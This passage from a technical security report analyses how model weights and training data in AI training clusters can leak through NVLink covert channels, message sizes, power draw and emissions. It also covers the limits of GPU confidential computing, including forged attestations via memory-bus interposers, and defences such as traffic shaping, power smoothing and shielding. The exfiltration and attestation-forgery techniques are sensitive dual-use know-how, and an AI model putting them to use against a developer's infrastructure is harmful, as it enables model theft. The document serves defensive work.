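Correcting transmission errors would lengthen these times. The channel with parallel transfers has a bit error rate of 4.78%. If the errors are independent, almost a third of 8-bit weights would contain at least one. The sender could add redundant data so that the receiver can correct the errors, but even an ideal error-correcting code would extend the 92 days to about 127. The sender would also have to transmit a saved copy of the weights, because those of a running job would change many times before the transfer was complete.

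These results don't measure how quickly an outsider could recover the weights from the same delays. In a dense model, the amount of data on a link depends on the model's structure and the batch, not on the values of the weights, so two models with the same structure but different weights should cause the same delays. An observer therefore can't recover the weights by timing NVLink traffic, however long they measure it, unless a sender deliberately encodes the weights in the delays.

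### What partial or approximate weights are worth

Many attackers don't need an exact copy. In simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, 5,000 traces were enough to copy an eight-layer network and match its accuracy of about 84%, although some of the copied weights were wrong. Small errors often disappeared because later rounding removed them or because the network turned both the correct and the incorrect value into zero. The researchers could not recover weights whose input was always zero, but those weights did not affect the network's output.

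With 6,000 and 7,000 traces, the simulated attack reversed the sign of every weight leading to one of the network's ten output categories, which sharply reduced accuracy. The researchers could detect and correct this error with a few labelled images per category.

Because models tolerate some error in their weights, an attacker could also recover a useful copy from less data than the weights' usual size suggests. Developers often run language models at 4 bits per weight with little loss of quality. At that precision, 70 billion weights take 35 GB, which would halve the transfer times for the full model in the table.

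A copy with missing layers is less useful, but it can shorten retraining. When Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered and trained new ones to replace the rest, each additional recovered layer reduced the number of training images they needed. The partial copies also helped them design altered images that fooled the original model.

Stealing part of a large language model might not save an attacker much. An attacker who tapped one of four pipeline stages might get a quarter of the layers, but would have to train the rest, which would probably still take a great deal of text and computing power. A single tap on a ring all-gather may instead miss a slice of every layer. Nobody seems to have tested how well a language model works with an eighth of every matrix missing, or how easily an attacker could repair it.

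The value of intercepted weights also depends on when the attacker captures them. Weights from halfway through training belong to a less capable model, and a pre-trained model still lacks the fine-tuning that makes it useful to customers. An attacker with enough computing power and suitable data could continue the training.

An attacker whose goal is the training text may need only a small part of the model. DAGER needs only the embeddings and the first layer's weights to reconstruct sentences from gradients, and the first pipeline stage normally holds both. A tap there could collect the weights the attack needs.

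## Encrypting the links, and what encryption leaves visible

Encryption is the most direct defence against taps on a link, but it does little against side channels. As of late 2026, it also slows some of a training cluster's links considerably.

### How AES-GCM protects a message

AES-GCM, the usual method for encrypting fast links, hides a message and lets the receiver detect any change to it. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and for each message the sender also uses a nonce, a number it must never reuse with that key. The AES cipher turns the key, the nonce and a counter into a stream of random-looking bits called a pad. The sender combines the pad with the message by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the data are 1010 and the pad is 0110, the encrypted data are 1100. The receiver computes the same pad and applies XOR again to recover 1010.

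The sender also computes a short tag, typically 16 bytes, from the key and the encrypted data. The tag can also cover an unencrypted header, such as an address. If the receiver computes the same tag, someone who holds the key produced the message and nobody has altered it since. The tag alone doesn't stop an attacker from resending an old message. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of NVIDIA's H100, found that the GPU's transfer engines prevent this by advancing the nonce after every transfer, so that an old message fails the check.

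Reusing a nonce even once is dangerous, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on hardware for verifying how developers use AI chips. If the same pad encrypts two messages, an attacker can XOR the ciphertexts to cancel the pad and get the difference between the originals. For a model's weights at two successive steps, that difference would be mostly zeros and would show which bits had changed.

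### Who holds the keys

A network operator can encrypt each cable separately, with keys in the equipment at both ends. This defeats a tap on the cable, but every switch decrypts the data before passing it on. With end-to-end encryption, only the sending and receiving machines hold the keys, so the switches forward data they can't decrypt. But if the keys are in the network cards, the tensors are still unencrypted inside the server, where a cloud operator could read them.

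Confidential computing is meant to exclude the operator as well. The server's processor encrypts the memory of a confidential virtual machine so the host's software can't read it. On the H100, a driver inside that virtual machine and a small processor on the GPU agree on a master secret. Gu and colleagues' list of the keys derived from that secret has 44 entries, with separate keys for different engines and usually for each direction of transfer.

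The customer also needs evidence that the machine is genuine, because an operator could write software that imitates a protected GPU. Each NVIDIA GPU contains an identity key from the factory. In a check called attestation, the GPU signs a report on its firmware with a second key, whose certificates lead back to NVIDIA, and a verifier compares the report with a list of approved values. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a NIST draft on confidential inference, describes a system that releases a model's decryption key only after attestation succeeds. Anyone who can forge an attestation could therefore obtain the key without breaking any encryption.

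### What an observer still sees

AES-GCM doesn't change the length of the data, but it adds a 16-byte tag to each packet. If the 134,217,728-byte pipeline message from the earlier example travelled in 4,096-byte packets, it would gain 32,768 tags, or 524,288 bytes. An observer could subtract this 0.4% increase. Message times also remain visible, but whether the observer can see the senders and final destinations depends on the type of encryption.

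| Observer and encryption | Contents | Sizes and times | Senders and destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap, each cable encrypted | Hidden | Visible | Mostly hidden beyond the cable's two ends |
| Switch operator, each cable encrypted | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Switch operator, end-to-end encryption | Hidden | Visible | Visible |

An operator with flow records can therefore still reconstruct how a job divides its work and estimate the model's dimensions.

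Encryption also leaves power draw and electromagnetic emissions visible, because the GPU has to decrypt the numbers before it can multiply them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that GPUs often drew slightly less power with confidential computing on, because they spent more time waiting for data. In a training run, the extra waiting presumably lengthens the low-power phase of each step, which an observer at the power meter would still see.

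Confidential computing removes a few sources of measurements. In this mode, NVIDIA disables detailed profiling of GPU programs and one of the GPU's timing functions to prevent leaks. Other clocks still work, and Asad and Grunseid used them for their measurements.

### Which links can be encrypted in late 2026

Whether NVLink traffic can be encrypted depends on the GPU generation. Confidential computing on Hopper, the H100's generation, at first supported only one GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a multi-GPU mode called Protected PCIe, but Gu and colleagues report that it leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to preserve speed. A Hopper server in this mode therefore exposes its tensor-parallel traffic to anyone who can tap NVLink. Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic, and Asad and Grunseid tested this on a server with eight B200 GPUs.

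NVIDIA advertises its next generation, Rubin, as the first to offer confidential computing across a whole rack, including NVLink. This suggests that Blackwell's protection does not extend to the 72-GPU racks. UALink, an open alternative to NVLink backed by AMD and others, includes encryption in its specification. There seem to be no independent measurements of encryption overhead on either interconnect.

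Encrypted PCIe traffic on Hopper and Blackwell goes through a staging buffer. The sender encrypts the data and places it in ordinary memory, and the receiver collects and decrypts it. There is also a standard for encrypting the PCIe link itself, but Linux gained initial support for it only in February 2026. Gu and colleagues cite NVIDIA driver notes that still list staging buffers as the only supported method.

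Encryption is widely available for Ethernet links between servers. Petrie and Aarne note that modern network cards, which run at up to 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second, commonly include encryption hardware. InfiniBand, the other main type of network for training clusters, does not encrypt message contents in its basic standard, so the card or the software has to add encryption. Links between sites can use ordinary network encryption, although Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this would stop a state.

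| Link | Encryption | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, Hopper and Blackwell | Yes, through staging buffers | About 10 GB/s per GPU |
| NVLink, Hopper | No | Tensors cross in plain form |
| NVLink, Blackwell | Yes | 11–18% less bandwidth |
| NVLink, Rubin | Advertised for whole racks | No independent measurements |
| UALink | In the specification | No independent measurements |
| Ethernet | Yes, in many network cards | Does not exclude the host's operator |
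| InfiniBand | Not in the basic standard | Card or software must add it |
| Between sites | Yes | Sizes and times stay visible |

The biggest gap is between servers when GPU confidential computing is on, because it blocks the network card from reading GPU memory directly. Data has to go from the GPU to its own server's processor, then to the other server's processor, then to the second GPU, passing through the slow staging buffers at both ends. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s through those buffers, a tenth of the card's speed, and only 3.5 GB/s towards the GPU in another test. They did not measure transfers between servers.

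In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, each GPU sent 7.66 GB during the gradient exchange. This takes about 0.08 seconds at 100 GB/s and 0.77 seconds at 10 GB/s, so the slower rate would add about 7% to a ten-second step if none of the extra time overlapped with computation. Sharded data parallelism sends 50% more data, so the slower rate would add about 10%. Both are rough estimates that leave out pipeline messages and the extra encryption needed for the network itself.

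A customer who rents several servers therefore chooses between encryption in the network cards and confidential computing. Encryption in the cards is fast and prevents anyone tapping the cables from reading the data, but the operator can still read the tensors inside each server. Confidential computing hides the tensors from the operator but makes the exchange between servers much slower. A developer that owns its servers will probably prefer encryption in the cards. Future hardware could remove this tradeoff by admitting both the GPU and the network card to the protected environment, so that they can exchange data directly.

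Frontier developers have mostly not disclosed publicly which links they encrypt. Given the blocked transfers between servers, it seems unlikely that many large training runs use GPU confidential computing throughout.

### What encryption costs in training

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would use about 3% of its computing power. They assume 75 operations per byte, 900 GB/s of traffic and a chip capable of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second:

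900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.034.

For PCIe, at the 128 GB/s given elsewhere in their report, the same formula gives about 0.5%. They present the result as an order-of-magnitude guide to computing power, energy and board space. It doesn't predict how much slower a training run would be.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at a company called Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown directly by running the same work on the same server with confidential computing on and off. They attribute the cost to four "boundaries", though only three of them involve encryption:

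- **PCIe copies.** These are slow, but cost little once the weights are on the GPU.
- **The command channel.** Each instruction to start a program on the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and about 31 in an eight-GPU setup.
- **NVLink.** Bandwidth falls by about 11% when the GPU's dedicated copy engines move the data and by about 18% when its main processors do. A small write takes 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.
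- **Switch multicast.** This feature, which lets an NVLink switch send one message to several GPUs, is unavailable.

The paper puts the bandwidth loss in collective operations at 10%, but its own figures imply larger losses. All-reduce fell from 185 to 156 GB/s (16%), and all-to-all, which mixture-of-experts models use, fell from 149 to 130 GB/s (13%).

The benchmark includes training, but only on a single server.

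| Model and parallelism | Step, unencrypted | Step, encrypted | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit, eight-way tensor | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model with 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters, eight-way expert | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid summarise the overhead of encryption in training as 10–13%, which excludes the larger overhead with 8-bit arithmetic. They suggest that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the training step, so communication takes up more of it. But the 8-bit step took longer than the 16-bit one even without encryption, so the reason for the larger overhead is unclear.

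They attribute the whole increase to encrypted collective operations. If all-reduce slowed as much as in the separate bandwidth test, it would have had to take up about 70% of the dense model's unencrypted 16-bit step to account for the 13%. Either this setup spent an unusually large share of its time communicating, or something else contributed, such as the command channel or the loss of multicast. A run that overlaps more communication with computation might slow down less.

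Encryption overhead was much lower for inference, at 1–3% with well-configured software, but it also depended on how much data the GPUs exchanged. In one comparison, the overhead for a model that used tensor parallelism in its attention rose from 9.0% with 4,000-token inputs to 14.5% with 32,000-token inputs. For a different model that avoided this exchange, the overhead fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. Splitting layers across fewer GPUs therefore reduces the overhead, if the model still fits in memory.

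### What NVIDIA's encryption leaves exposed

Gu and colleagues looked for information that a hostile host could still see or change while a single H100 ran in confidential mode. They instrumented NVIDIA's drivers and examined the staging buffers to reconstruct how the virtual machine and GPU communicate.

The contents of commands to the GPU's control processor were encrypted, but the records that organise them were not. A host could see when a command was waiting, its sequence number and how many memory blocks it occupied. Commands that took more than one block were rare enough that their length could reveal their type with high accuracy. The host couldn't forge a command, but it could change the pointers to the next command, which might make the GPU skip or repeat commands.

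Timing revealed the approximate size of some memory transfers. Among 4,394 transfers between the virtual machine and the control processor, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. The researchers recommend making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays. They also found that commands to erase GPU memory were signed but not encrypted, so a host could see when the GPU was clearing memory.

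The study shows that these leaks could let a host follow some of the GPU's management activity, most of which probably reveals little about a model's structure. It gives no example of recovering a model or its training data from them. Weights and training data pass through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, whose protections the researchers could only infer. The tests used one GPU, so they don't cover encrypted NVLink. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

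### Attacks through the memory bus

Confidential computing on a GPU depends on confidential computing on the server's main processor, which several research teams broke in 2025 with cheap hardware. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built an interposer, a device that sits between a processor and a memory module and records what passes, for less than $1,000. An earlier study had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The *TEE.fail* attack was the first of this kind on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Intel's response, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), notes that two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, applied to the older DDR4.

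Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory without a fresh nonce, so the same data written to the same address always gives the same encrypted result. If a block has only a few possible contents, an attacker can build a dictionary that matches each encrypted result to its contents. Some software for signing messages looks up values in a small table, and the secret key determines which entries it reads. Chuang and colleagues recognised those entries in encrypted form and recovered the key used to authenticate an Intel machine's attestations, from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date.

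This method is poorly suited to reading weights directly. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and the eight 2-byte weights in each block have too many possible combinations to list in a dictionary. The stolen key is more useful, because it lets an attacker sign false attestations on any computer. Chuang and colleagues combined a false attestation with a genuine NVIDIA attestation borrowed from another machine. Their computer then passed NVIDIA's check while running the customer's GPU workload without protection. They did not extract a key from the GPU or break the encryption on PCIe or NVLink. A customer who trusted the false attestation would have sent the model to an unprotected machine.

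This attack would be difficult for an intruder who only plants an interposer. The device observes one memory channel out of at least 16, so Chuang and colleagues modified the operating system to move the data they wanted onto that channel. The attack is much more practical for a dishonest operator, who controls both the hardware and the software and whom confidential computing is often supposed to exclude.

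Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel said the new research did not change its position, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. They describe a different defence, in which customers accept attestations only from specific processors they know are in secure buildings. This helps a developer with its own guarded site, but a customer renting cloud servers still has to trust whoever guards the building.

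Attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which the chips derive their attestation keys. Milan is an older generation, but an attacker could use a forged attestation to fool a verifier that still accepts it.

Confidential computing still protects a customer from other tenants and from an intruder who has taken over the host's software but can't attack the hardware or its firmware. It is much weaker than a customer would expect from the encrypted links if the operator is willing to modify its own servers.

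### Switches that add up gradients

Some switches speed up training by adding gradients as they pass through, which they can't do with data encrypted by AES-GCM. Suppose two GPUs send the numbers 3 and 5, and their pads turn these into 5 and 4. The switch would add these to get 9, and removing both pads afterwards wouldn't give the correct sum, 8. The authentication tags wouldn't match the new number either.

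The developer can give up summing in the switch and use a ring. In the 70-billion-parameter example, each GPU then sends 7.66 GB instead of 4.4 GB.

Alternatively, the switch can hold the keys, decrypt the gradients, add them and encrypt the sum. Petrie and Aarne propose this for their own system, where the switch would need the same protections as the accelerators. Such a switch would be an especially valuable target because, unlike a link in a ring, it receives every GPU's whole gradient separately, which would make it much easier for an attacker to reconstruct training text.

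Multicast causes a milder version of the same conflict. If every pair of GPUs shares its own key, a switch can't send one encrypted message to several receivers, because only one of them could decrypt it. This may be why NVIDIA disables multicast in confidential mode. Petrie and Aarne instead give each sender one key, which it shares with all its approved receivers. With this scheme, 1,000 GPUs need 1,000 keys instead of 499,500. But an attacker who compromises one receiver could read everything its senders transmit to the group, or impersonate them.

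Some federated learning systems use another cryptographic method to add numbers without revealing them. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its gradient and the other subtracts. The switch receives only the disguised gradients, and the random numbers cancel when it adds the gradients together. The gradients would have to be converted to integers first, because rounding would otherwise stop the random numbers from cancelling exactly. In a large group, generating a random number for every gradient value and every pair of GPUs would also take a lot of computation.

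## Reducing the signals that remain

Encryption leaves delays, message sizes, power draw and emissions mostly unchanged. An operator can weaken these signals by keeping tenants apart, making traffic uniform, smoothing power draw or shielding the hardware. Engineers developed most of these measures for other purposes, such as protecting electricity grids, and few researchers have measured how well they protect a training run or how much overhead they would add.

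### Counters and clocks

Restricting access to NVLink's performance counters has almost no downside, but removes only part of the leak. *NVBleed* tested this defence on an attack that identified which of 50 characters a victim was rendering in Blender. With full access, the attack's F1 score was 91.56%. Limiting the counters to one reading per second still left it above 40%, compared with 2% for guessing. With no counters at all, the attacker estimated the victim's traffic from delays in its own transfers and scored over 83%. Blocking the counters helped less than slowing them, apparently because the attacker could still time its transfers at full speed.

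An operator might not need to block every counter. In the same experiments, some NVLink counters did not change when another program used the link. Leaving only those open would let customers tune their own programs without seeing their neighbours' traffic.

In 2019, NVIDIA released a driver update that lets administrators restrict access to the counters, but the restriction doesn't work if the attacker can choose the driver. Each virtual machine runs its own driver, and *NVBleed* reports that the major cloud providers let customers install any version. An attacker can therefore install an older driver and read the counters on its own GPUs. The victim's updated driver can't prevent this, because the attacker's requests don't pass through it. To be effective, the restriction has to be in something customers can't replace, such as the GPU's firmware or the software that the provider uses to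 manage virtual machines.

Coarser clocks limit how finely an attacker can measure delays. If the clock advances only once per millisecond, the attacker cannot time a single 0.2-millisecond copy, but can still count how many copies finish between ticks. In the earlier example, the count would be five on an idle link and about three on a busy one. The attacker loses detail within each millisecond, but can still detect a gradient exchange that lasts a second. Programs can also build substitute clocks from other events. Legitimate users, meanwhile, need precise clocks to measure performance.

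### Separating tenants

Giving each customer separate GPUs is not enough to prevent leakage if the GPUs share an NVLink network. In the cloud experiment with two virtual machines, each machine had two of a server's four GPUs. The victim's data moved only between its own two GPUs, yet the counters on one of the attacker's GPUs changed in step with those transfers. It is therefore safer to rent all the GPUs on an NVLink network to a single customer. If that network spans a 72-GPU rack, a customer who needs 40 GPUs would leave 32 idle (44% of the rack).

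Separating tenants on the wider network wastes capacity in a similar way. If a developer reserves one of Meta's 3,072-GPU pods for a job that needs 2,048, a third of the pod is idle. The developer can fill the idle GPUs with its own smaller jobs, but any of those jobs could contain malicious code.

Even a customer with its own pod depends on the operator's management network. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing standards, recommends isolating this network and protecting it as one of the building's most sensitive, because an intruder there could move across the whole cluster.

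Tenants who must share a link could each get a fixed part of its bandwidth. This prevents contention leaks only if nobody can borrow unused bandwidth. Suppose two tenants share a 50 GB/s link and each is guaranteed half. If one can use the whole link while the other is idle, it can tell when the other starts sending because its speed drops. If both always get exactly 25 GB/s, their speeds don't reveal anything about each other's traffic.

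The slowdown from reducing link bandwidth depends on how much of a training step the job spends communicating. For the 70-billion-parameter model, halving the bandwidth of a 100 GB/s link would lengthen the gradient exchange from 0.08 to 0.15 seconds, adding less than 1% to a ten-second step. For a mixture-of-experts model that spends 44% of each step on expert exchanges, it would lengthen the step by about 44%. NVLink hardware doesn't support the kind of partitioning that researchers have proposed for single GPUs, in which a monitor detects contention and then separates the users.

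### Making traffic uniform

Traffic shaping hides the sizes and timing of messages by making traffic look the same whatever the job is doing. Most of the research concerns web browsing and household devices. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) describes a gateway that sends at a constant rate by delaying data when there is too much and adding dummy data when there is too little.

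Dense training sends messages of constant size on a regular schedule, and an observer can use that regularity to estimate the model's structure. If the sender only cut every message into equal pieces, the observer could still count the pieces to work out the message's size. A 134 MB pipeline message, for example, would become 128 pieces of about 1 MB. To hide the total, the sender also has to fill the gaps between messages with dummy traffic.

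The table shows the overhead of sending at a constant rate in the 70-billion-parameter example, where each GPU sends 7.66 GB of gradients per ten-second step over a 100 GB/s link. In this calculation, each GPU sends its gradients only after the computation ends.

| Constant rate | Length of step | Data sent per step | Compared with the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB/s | 10.0 s | 1,000 GB | 131 times |
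| 10 GB/s | 10.7 s | 107 GB | 14 times |
| 2 GB/s | 13.8 s | 28 GB | 3.6 times |
| 1 GB/s | 17.6 s | 18 GB | 2.3 times |

A rate of 10 GB/s looks practical if the network has enough spare capacity for the dummy data. Lower rates would cause more delay than the table shows, because pipeline messages would also have to wait.

A busy link needs less dummy data to fill its gaps, but it also has less spare capacity. If expert exchanges keep a link busy for 44% of each step, filling the gaps would multiply its traffic by 2.3 without slowing that job, but no other job could use the link. Links between parts of a cluster may not have enough capacity to do this for even one job. Meta's network provided a seventh of its full bandwidth between pods. At that ratio, 100 GB/s network cards could send only about 14 GB/s each when all of them send to other pods. Running the gradient exchange at that constant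 rate would lengthen each step by about 5%.

Padding messages slows training. If expert exchanges take 44% of each step, the padding that completely hid expert counts in Yang and Liu's work would lengthen the step by about 75%, while their lighter padding would lengthen it by about 17%.

An option with less overhead is possible in some mixture-of-experts models because they already give each expert a fixed number of token slots and let surplus tokens skip that expert. If the software also sent the empty slots, message sizes would no longer depend on the text. With 25% more slots than an even spread requires, the step would take about 11% longer, and the skipped tokens might reduce the model's quality.

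Adding dummy messages at random takes less bandwidth but protects less. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025), which covers attempts to identify the websites people visit through an anonymity network, reports that random dummy packets make attacks less successful but that deep-learning classifiers can still find patterns in the timing. Training is probably harder to protect this way than a single web visit, because an observer can average out the random packets over thousands of steps.

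Shaping also protects only the links beyond the device that does it. A device at the edge of a site would hide the traffic pattern from someone tapping the cable to another site, but not from an operator reading switch records inside. Long-distance cables may be the most practical place for shaping because there are few of them. Nobody seems to have published measurements of constant-rate shaping in a training cluster. Even with such shaping, power draw would still reveal the length of each training step.

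### Smoothing power

A job with 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating, according to *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026). *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from a large training job in which most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Generators and long transmission lines naturally oscillate at close to these frequencies, so regular power swings could build up into damaging ones.

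Researchers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA compared three ways to smooth a training cluster's power draw. Software can run extra matrix multiplications on GPUs when their activity drops. NVIDIA's GB200 can keep its power draw above a minimum and limit how quickly it changes. Batteries can charge when the GPUs draw little power and discharge when the GPUs draw more.

| Method | Cost | Swings that remain |
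|---|---|---|
| Extra work from software | Under 5% slower, plus wasted energy | Small, if power stays near the maximum |
| GPU power floor | 10.5% more energy in a simulation | At least 20% of rated power |
| Rack batteries | $0.35 per watt for a prototype | Mostly slow changes |

The GPU power floor leaves large swings because it can't be set above 90% of the GPU's rated power, while short peaks can reach 110%. A 100-megawatt job would therefore break a utility's 10-megawatt limit on rapid changes. The software method can hold power higher, but it needs readings every millisecond, and a fault in the extra work can crash the training job. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of data-center power systems, treats software smoothing as only a supplement to other methods.

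Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt battery system and tested it with power traces from training. It used 19% less energy than software smoothing on a two-GPU server. They estimate that at $0.35 per watt, the equipment would cost less than 1.25% of the price of a GB200 rack.

Their system lets the power drawn from the grid change by at most 10% of the rack's rated power per second. Above about 0.016 cycles per second (0.1/2π), the battery weakens regular swings roughly in proportion to their frequency. A one-second training cycle has 63 times that frequency, so its swings shrink to about 1/63 of their size. The 4.2-megawatt drop calculated earlier for 16,384 GPUs would become about 67 kilowatts. With a ten-second cycle, the drop would shrink only about sixfold, to roughly 0.7 megawatts, so large runs with long steps might remain easier to see.

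Smoothing also leaves average power almost unchanged, so an observer can still tell when a long run starts and stops. It is unclear whether a detector could recognise the weakened cycle at a building's meter. Kimpson and colleagues assumed in their main tests that the power equipment between the GPUs and the meter did not change the signal. An inspector who relies on this signal could ask to measure it between the GPUs and the batteries.

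Batteries smooth the power signal only on the grid's side of them, so their position determines which observers they protect against. A battery that smooths power for the whole site does not hide the signal at an individual server.

| Where smoothing happens | Observer who sees less | Observer who still sees the swings |
|---|---|---|
| Site battery | On the building's power feed | Anyone measuring inside the building |
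| Rack battery | On any cable upstream of the rack | Anyone measuring inside the rack or reading GPU telemetry |
| GPU | On the GPU's own power cable as well | Anyone who can detect the remaining 20% or more |

Grid operators and developers both have some reason to favor putting batteries in the rack. Choukse and colleagues prefer rack batteries because storage farther upstream leaves more of the building's electrical equipment exposed to power swings. But a rack battery also creates a new source of telemetry. Its charging current mirrors the swings it removes, so an intruder who can read the battery's controller might recover them.

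Turning off GPU telemetry doesn't remove the power signal. Rahman and Tajdari connected a workstation to a smart plug that measured power once per second. For ordinary workloads, the plug's reading was close to 76 watts plus 0.97 times the GPU's own power reading. Someone who could measure power at the cable would therefore have seen almost the same changes as someone with access to the GPU's sensors, at least on a machine with a single GPU.

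### How noise limits a leak

Shielding weakens a signal and jamming adds noise to it. The Shannon–Hartley formula gives the most information that any receiver could get from what remains:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band, S is the signal's power and N is the noise's power. If signal and noise are equally strong, log₂(1 + 1) is 1, so a 1 GHz band can carry a billion bits per second.

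To limit this band to 1,000 bits per second, the logarithm must be no more than 0.000001. S/N then has to be about 0.0000007, so the noise must be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. This ratio is about −62 decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a post from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this calculation to argue that a data center can limit leaks without eliminating them. Some shielded enclosures already weaken radio signals between 100 MHz and 10 GHz by 100 dB, but a rack of AI hardware needs openings for air, water, power and fibre, which make that level harder to reach. MIRI therefore proposes a cheaper metal enclosure around eight racks, with bent passages for the openings and a jammer inside. The enclosure also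 keeps the jammer from disturbing equipment outside.

Power cables need filters, but the filters must pass the supply frequency, and commercial filters also pass signals in the kilohertz range. A 10 kHz band can carry 10,000 bits per second if signal and noise are equally strong, and about 67,000 if the signal is 100 times as strong. A unit of eight racks has 64 power cables, which together could carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second. MIRI expects that adding noise to the cables would reduce each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second.

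This gap in the filters also matters for ordinary side channels. When Gargiulo and Kulp recognised training from a GPU's current, almost all the useful variation was below 20 kHz. A filter that blocks only higher frequencies would leave much of that signal in place.

The formula applies to both covert channels and side channels, but covert channels will probably come closer to the limit, because someone who controls a transmitter can choose an efficient code, while a training job leaks whatever its hardware happens to emit. By averaging over many steps, an observer can slowly recover a detail that stays constant, but no faster than the formula allows.

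### What the 1% estimate covers

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per eight-rack unit, or about 0.1–0.5% of the hardware's price at $4 million per rack. It expects the total to stay below 1% of the cluster's cost. The range is wide because manufacturers mostly make suitable power filters to order, so the bulk price is uncertain. The author describes the work as a three-week research sprint and recommends building a prototype and having others attack it before anyone relies on the design.

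The estimate excludes guards and inspections. Taking apart ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Training may also cost more to protect than inference. Trusted equipment at the enclosure's boundary could stop hidden signals in optical fibres by converting the light to electrical signals and back. MIRI puts the cost of doing this for every pre-training link at a single-digit percentage of the servers' price, which could take the total above 1%.

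The design assumes that a data center's owner has agreed to limits on AI work but might secretly send data past the inspectors, which is a different problem from model theft. The owner must avoid being caught even once, so a moderate chance of detection may deter cheating.

Random inspections work best when many machines contain hidden devices. If a fraction p of the machines contain them and inspectors check n machines without missing any devices in those machines, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With devices in 5% of machines, checking 50 gives a 92% chance. With a device in one machine out of 1,000, checking ten gives only a 1% chance. An owner who wants to run secret work on a large scale probably needs many devices, but a spy who wants a password may need only one.

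A thief may also be willing to be caught after the theft, because the victim can't take the information back. Sensors that look for unexpected transmissions would not detect someone who only listens to a GPU's normal emissions. But a developer protecting its own model has an advantage over MIRI's inspectors because it controls the building and can choose the hardware.

Thiergart and colleagues plan for this kind of adversary and set stricter requirements than MIRI. They want builders to design radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning into a facility from the start, with shielded enclosures for racks that process protected models. They warn that operators can't add these at short notice, whereas MIRI thinks a cheaper retrofit would be enough for its purpose. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, data-center standards outside classified facilities rarely recommend sufficient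 protection against emissions.

### Choosing a limit for each secret

MIRI accepts leaks of a few thousand bits per second because they would be too slow to coordinate most secret training. A single unit leaking at that rate would also take years to leak the weights of a large model. But if 100 units each leaked 5,000 bits per second from different parts of a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight, all the weights would leak in less than a week.

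A defender can calculate a limit on the leak rate by dividing the size of a secret by the time it has to stay secret. The table assumes the worst case, in which every leaked bit is useful to the attacker.

| Secret | Size | Time to protect it | Highest safe rate for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight | 35 GB | 1 year | 8,900 bit/s |
| Fine-tuning adapter | 84 MB | 1 year | 21 bit/s |
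| Short training document | 10 KB | 1 year | 0.003 bit/s |
| Description of a model's structure | 1 KB | 1 year | 0.0003 bit/s |
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 1 day | 0.003 bit/s |

Thiergart and colleagues similarly propose physically limiting the outgoing bandwidth of ordinary network connections from areas that hold weights, so that a thief could not remove a model quickly even if other defences failed.

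Limiting the leakage rate works for a whole model but not for small secrets such as an encryption key or the model's structure, because no affordable enclosure is likely to keep every channel below one bit every few minutes. Changing the key every hour instead of every day raises its safe leakage rate to 0.07 bits per second, which is still very low. A developer can't keep changing its model's structure this way, so it has to keep observers out of range or make the signal independent of the structure, as constant-rate traffic does on a network link.
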